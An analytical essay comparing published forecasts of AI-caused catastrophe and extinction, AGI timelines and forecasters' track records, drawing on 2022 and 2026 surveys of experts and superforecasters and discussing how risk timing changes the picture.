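The value of a delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is in the coming years, and published estimates vary widely. Some prominent estimates come from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its findings on 11 October 2026, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. According to news reports, superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%, while AI experts put it at 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures are 0.4% and 3%.

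### The 2022 tournament

These numbers appear to be four years old. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* lists the median answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as 2.13%, 12%, 0.38% and 3%, and all four match the Commission's figures after rounding. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

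Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* describes a forecasting exercise with about 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, and 88 superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of 16, with $1,000 prizes for the most useful comments. Each team then read another team's reasoning and could revise its own forecasts. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%.

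The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the Commission acknowledges a "wide divergence" between forecasters. It estimates that malicious use of AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life worldwide by 2100, roughly as much as obesity. The obesity figure is based on far more data, since no malicious use of AI has yet caused harm on a global scale.

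### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put the 10% question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked for separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The panel's overall medians appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

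| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk over the whole century has hardly changed since 2022, but they now expect more of that risk to come early. Their estimate for the period up to 2030 is ten times as high, even though about half as much time is left, so the implied yearly risk has risen nearly twentyfold. The experts' estimates are lower than in 2022, but the 2026 panel consists of different people.

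In December 2024 AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, with a vaguer question, of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It released the results, based on 1,580 responses, in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

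This 10% is not comparable with the LEAP experts' 10% for rapid progress. The researchers' question had no deadline, and people could lose power permanently without a tenth of them dying. The median also hides a great deal of disagreement. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Individual estimates range even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of 0% from AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also cites the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5% in March 2026.

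The 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* from RAND, a US research organization, covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of threats that people create or make worse. A finding about the direction of risk is easier to defend than a probability, but it doesn't show how fast the risk is rising.

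### Dates for the technology

Forecasters who name a year are usually predicting when a technology will arrive, not when a catastrophe will happen. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest round, that year moved up to 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, it was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap must come largely from how people respond to the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even larger gap, 69 years, in the 2023 survey.

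*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP's experts give a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

Some prominent people in AI safety expect much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Even in this community, most people think such extreme risks are a few years away.

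*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts by five groups of experts, found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

### Is the disagreement about growth or about danger?

Two forecasters can give different risks because they expect different technology, or because they disagree about how dangerous the same technology would be. With only two possible speeds of progress, the risk is

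risk = P × D_rapid + (1 − P) × D_slow

where P is the chance of rapid progress and each D is the risk at that speed. Using the LEAP experts' figures for 2100, D_rapid is 10% and D_slow is 2%. Raising P from 20% to 80% then raises the risk from 3.6% to 8.4%, a little more than double. (Medians don't combine exactly in this way, so the calculation is only a guide.)

In 2026 the experts' overall estimate for 2100 was about twice the superforecasters'. Growth alone doesn't explain this gap, because the groups would have to disagree about AI progress almost as much as in that example, and they disagree less than that. A few weeks earlier, the institute had asked both groups how important AI would be by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity (superforecasters gave 34%), a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture (23%) and an 11% chance that it would rank with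 the rise of humans (8.5%). On most questions the two groups expect similar progress, and where they differ, experts tend to expect more, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Insider.gr reports that experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress. That implies about 10% for experts and 5% for superforecasters by 2100, so the gap remains even when both groups imagine the same technology in 2030. They could still expect different rates of progress after 2030, but these forecasts also suggest that most of the present gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

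Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. But superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by that date at less than half the experts' figure. This suggests that superforecasters think serious accidents and attacks are at least as likely as experts do, but are more confident that these will stay limited.

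Differences in expected progress probably explained more of the gap between experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates in 2022 than they do now. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in that year's tournament gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. Both gaps have since narrowed, but the gap in risk narrowed mostly because the experts' estimate is lower, not because superforecasters came to expect faster progress and therefore more danger. The experts' estimate may be lower mainly because different experts were surveyed.

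The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most direct study of the disagreement in April and May 2023, bringing together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. Participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

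The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% when the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a major fall in population or very low well-being. Some of this convergence comes from the broader definition. Still, many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could do enormous harm, but not this century. Much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about timing, either because they expected the technology to improve slowly or because they expected harm to take a long time to follow.

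Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do. In the 2026 survey, both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that low forecasts of catastrophe are not an argument against regulation, because the forecasters may be assuming it will happen.

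### Who has predicted the speed of AI correctly?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

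| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
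| AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

These misses are not independent, because AI progress sped up in 2024 and anyone who expected it to return to its earlier pace would have been too low on nearly every question. Todd says this was a big reason for his own errors. The record is good evidence that forecasters were slow to accept the new trend, but it covers only one short period, in which predicting fast progress always worked.

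But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as Todd agrees. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania therefore separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which has come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which has not so far.

Todd's finding that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress is a reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario in catastrophe forecasts. If superforecasters were certain of rapid progress, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would roughly double, from 2.4% to about 5%. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate would double from 5% to 10%, and their estimate for 2030 would more than triple, from 0.3% to 1%.

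A larger correction would require evidence that forecasters also underestimate how dangerous a given level of technology is, and their errors about how fast technology advances don't show this. A forecaster can be badly wrong about when AI will be able to design a pathogen and still be right about how well society would cope with one.

The two errors could have a common cause, though. A forecaster who always expects the world to stay much as it is will underestimate both progress and disasters. To look for such a pattern, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the 2022 participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-term forecasts, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100. This weakens the case for trusting either the optimists or the pessimists because of their track record, but it can't show who is right about an event that has never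 happened.

### When the model decides the answer

The 1960 population curve beat conventional projections for decades before it failed, which is a reason not to trust forecasters just because they have recently been right about the speed of growth. Because the curve was hyperbolic, fitting it to data on any growing population would have predicted a doomsday, and the data could change only the date.

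Forecasts of AI have the same weakness. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need and how quickly the available computation was growing, and from these arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with correctly predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but considers its date about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

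Both dates depend on assumptions about feedback rather than on measurement, because a model without feedback can't predict an intelligence explosion and a model in which every doubling is faster than the last always will. A forecast from a model with feedback is more convincing if its date changes little when the modeller weakens or removes that feedback.

### What a probability "by 2100" leaves out

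Forecasters could all agree that the risk by 2100 is 10% and still disagree about when the catastrophe would come. The first row of the table spreads that 10% evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, and the table then puts all of it in a single decade.

| When the risk occurs | Yearly risk during that time | Risk by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2100 | 0.14% | 0.6% | 2% | 3.4% | 10% |
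| 2027–2036 | 1.05% | 4.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2041–2050 | 1.05% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2091–2100 | 1.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The risk by 2030 is seven times as high in the second row as in the first. In the second row, protection that takes ten years to build would arrive after all the danger had passed. In the last row, people would have more than sixty years to prepare.

Forecasts for several dates give a rough idea of the timing. The LEAP experts' medians for rapid progress are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% after that. Their overall medians imply a yearly risk of 0.06% to 0.09% throughout the century.

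In the "dangerous decade" scenario, the yearly risk keeps doubling. If it started at 0.2% and doubled every two years, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe would pass 50% in about 2040. The experts' median for 2050 is far lower, at 5%, even when they assume rapid progress. They agree that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but some expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster kills a tenth of humanity.
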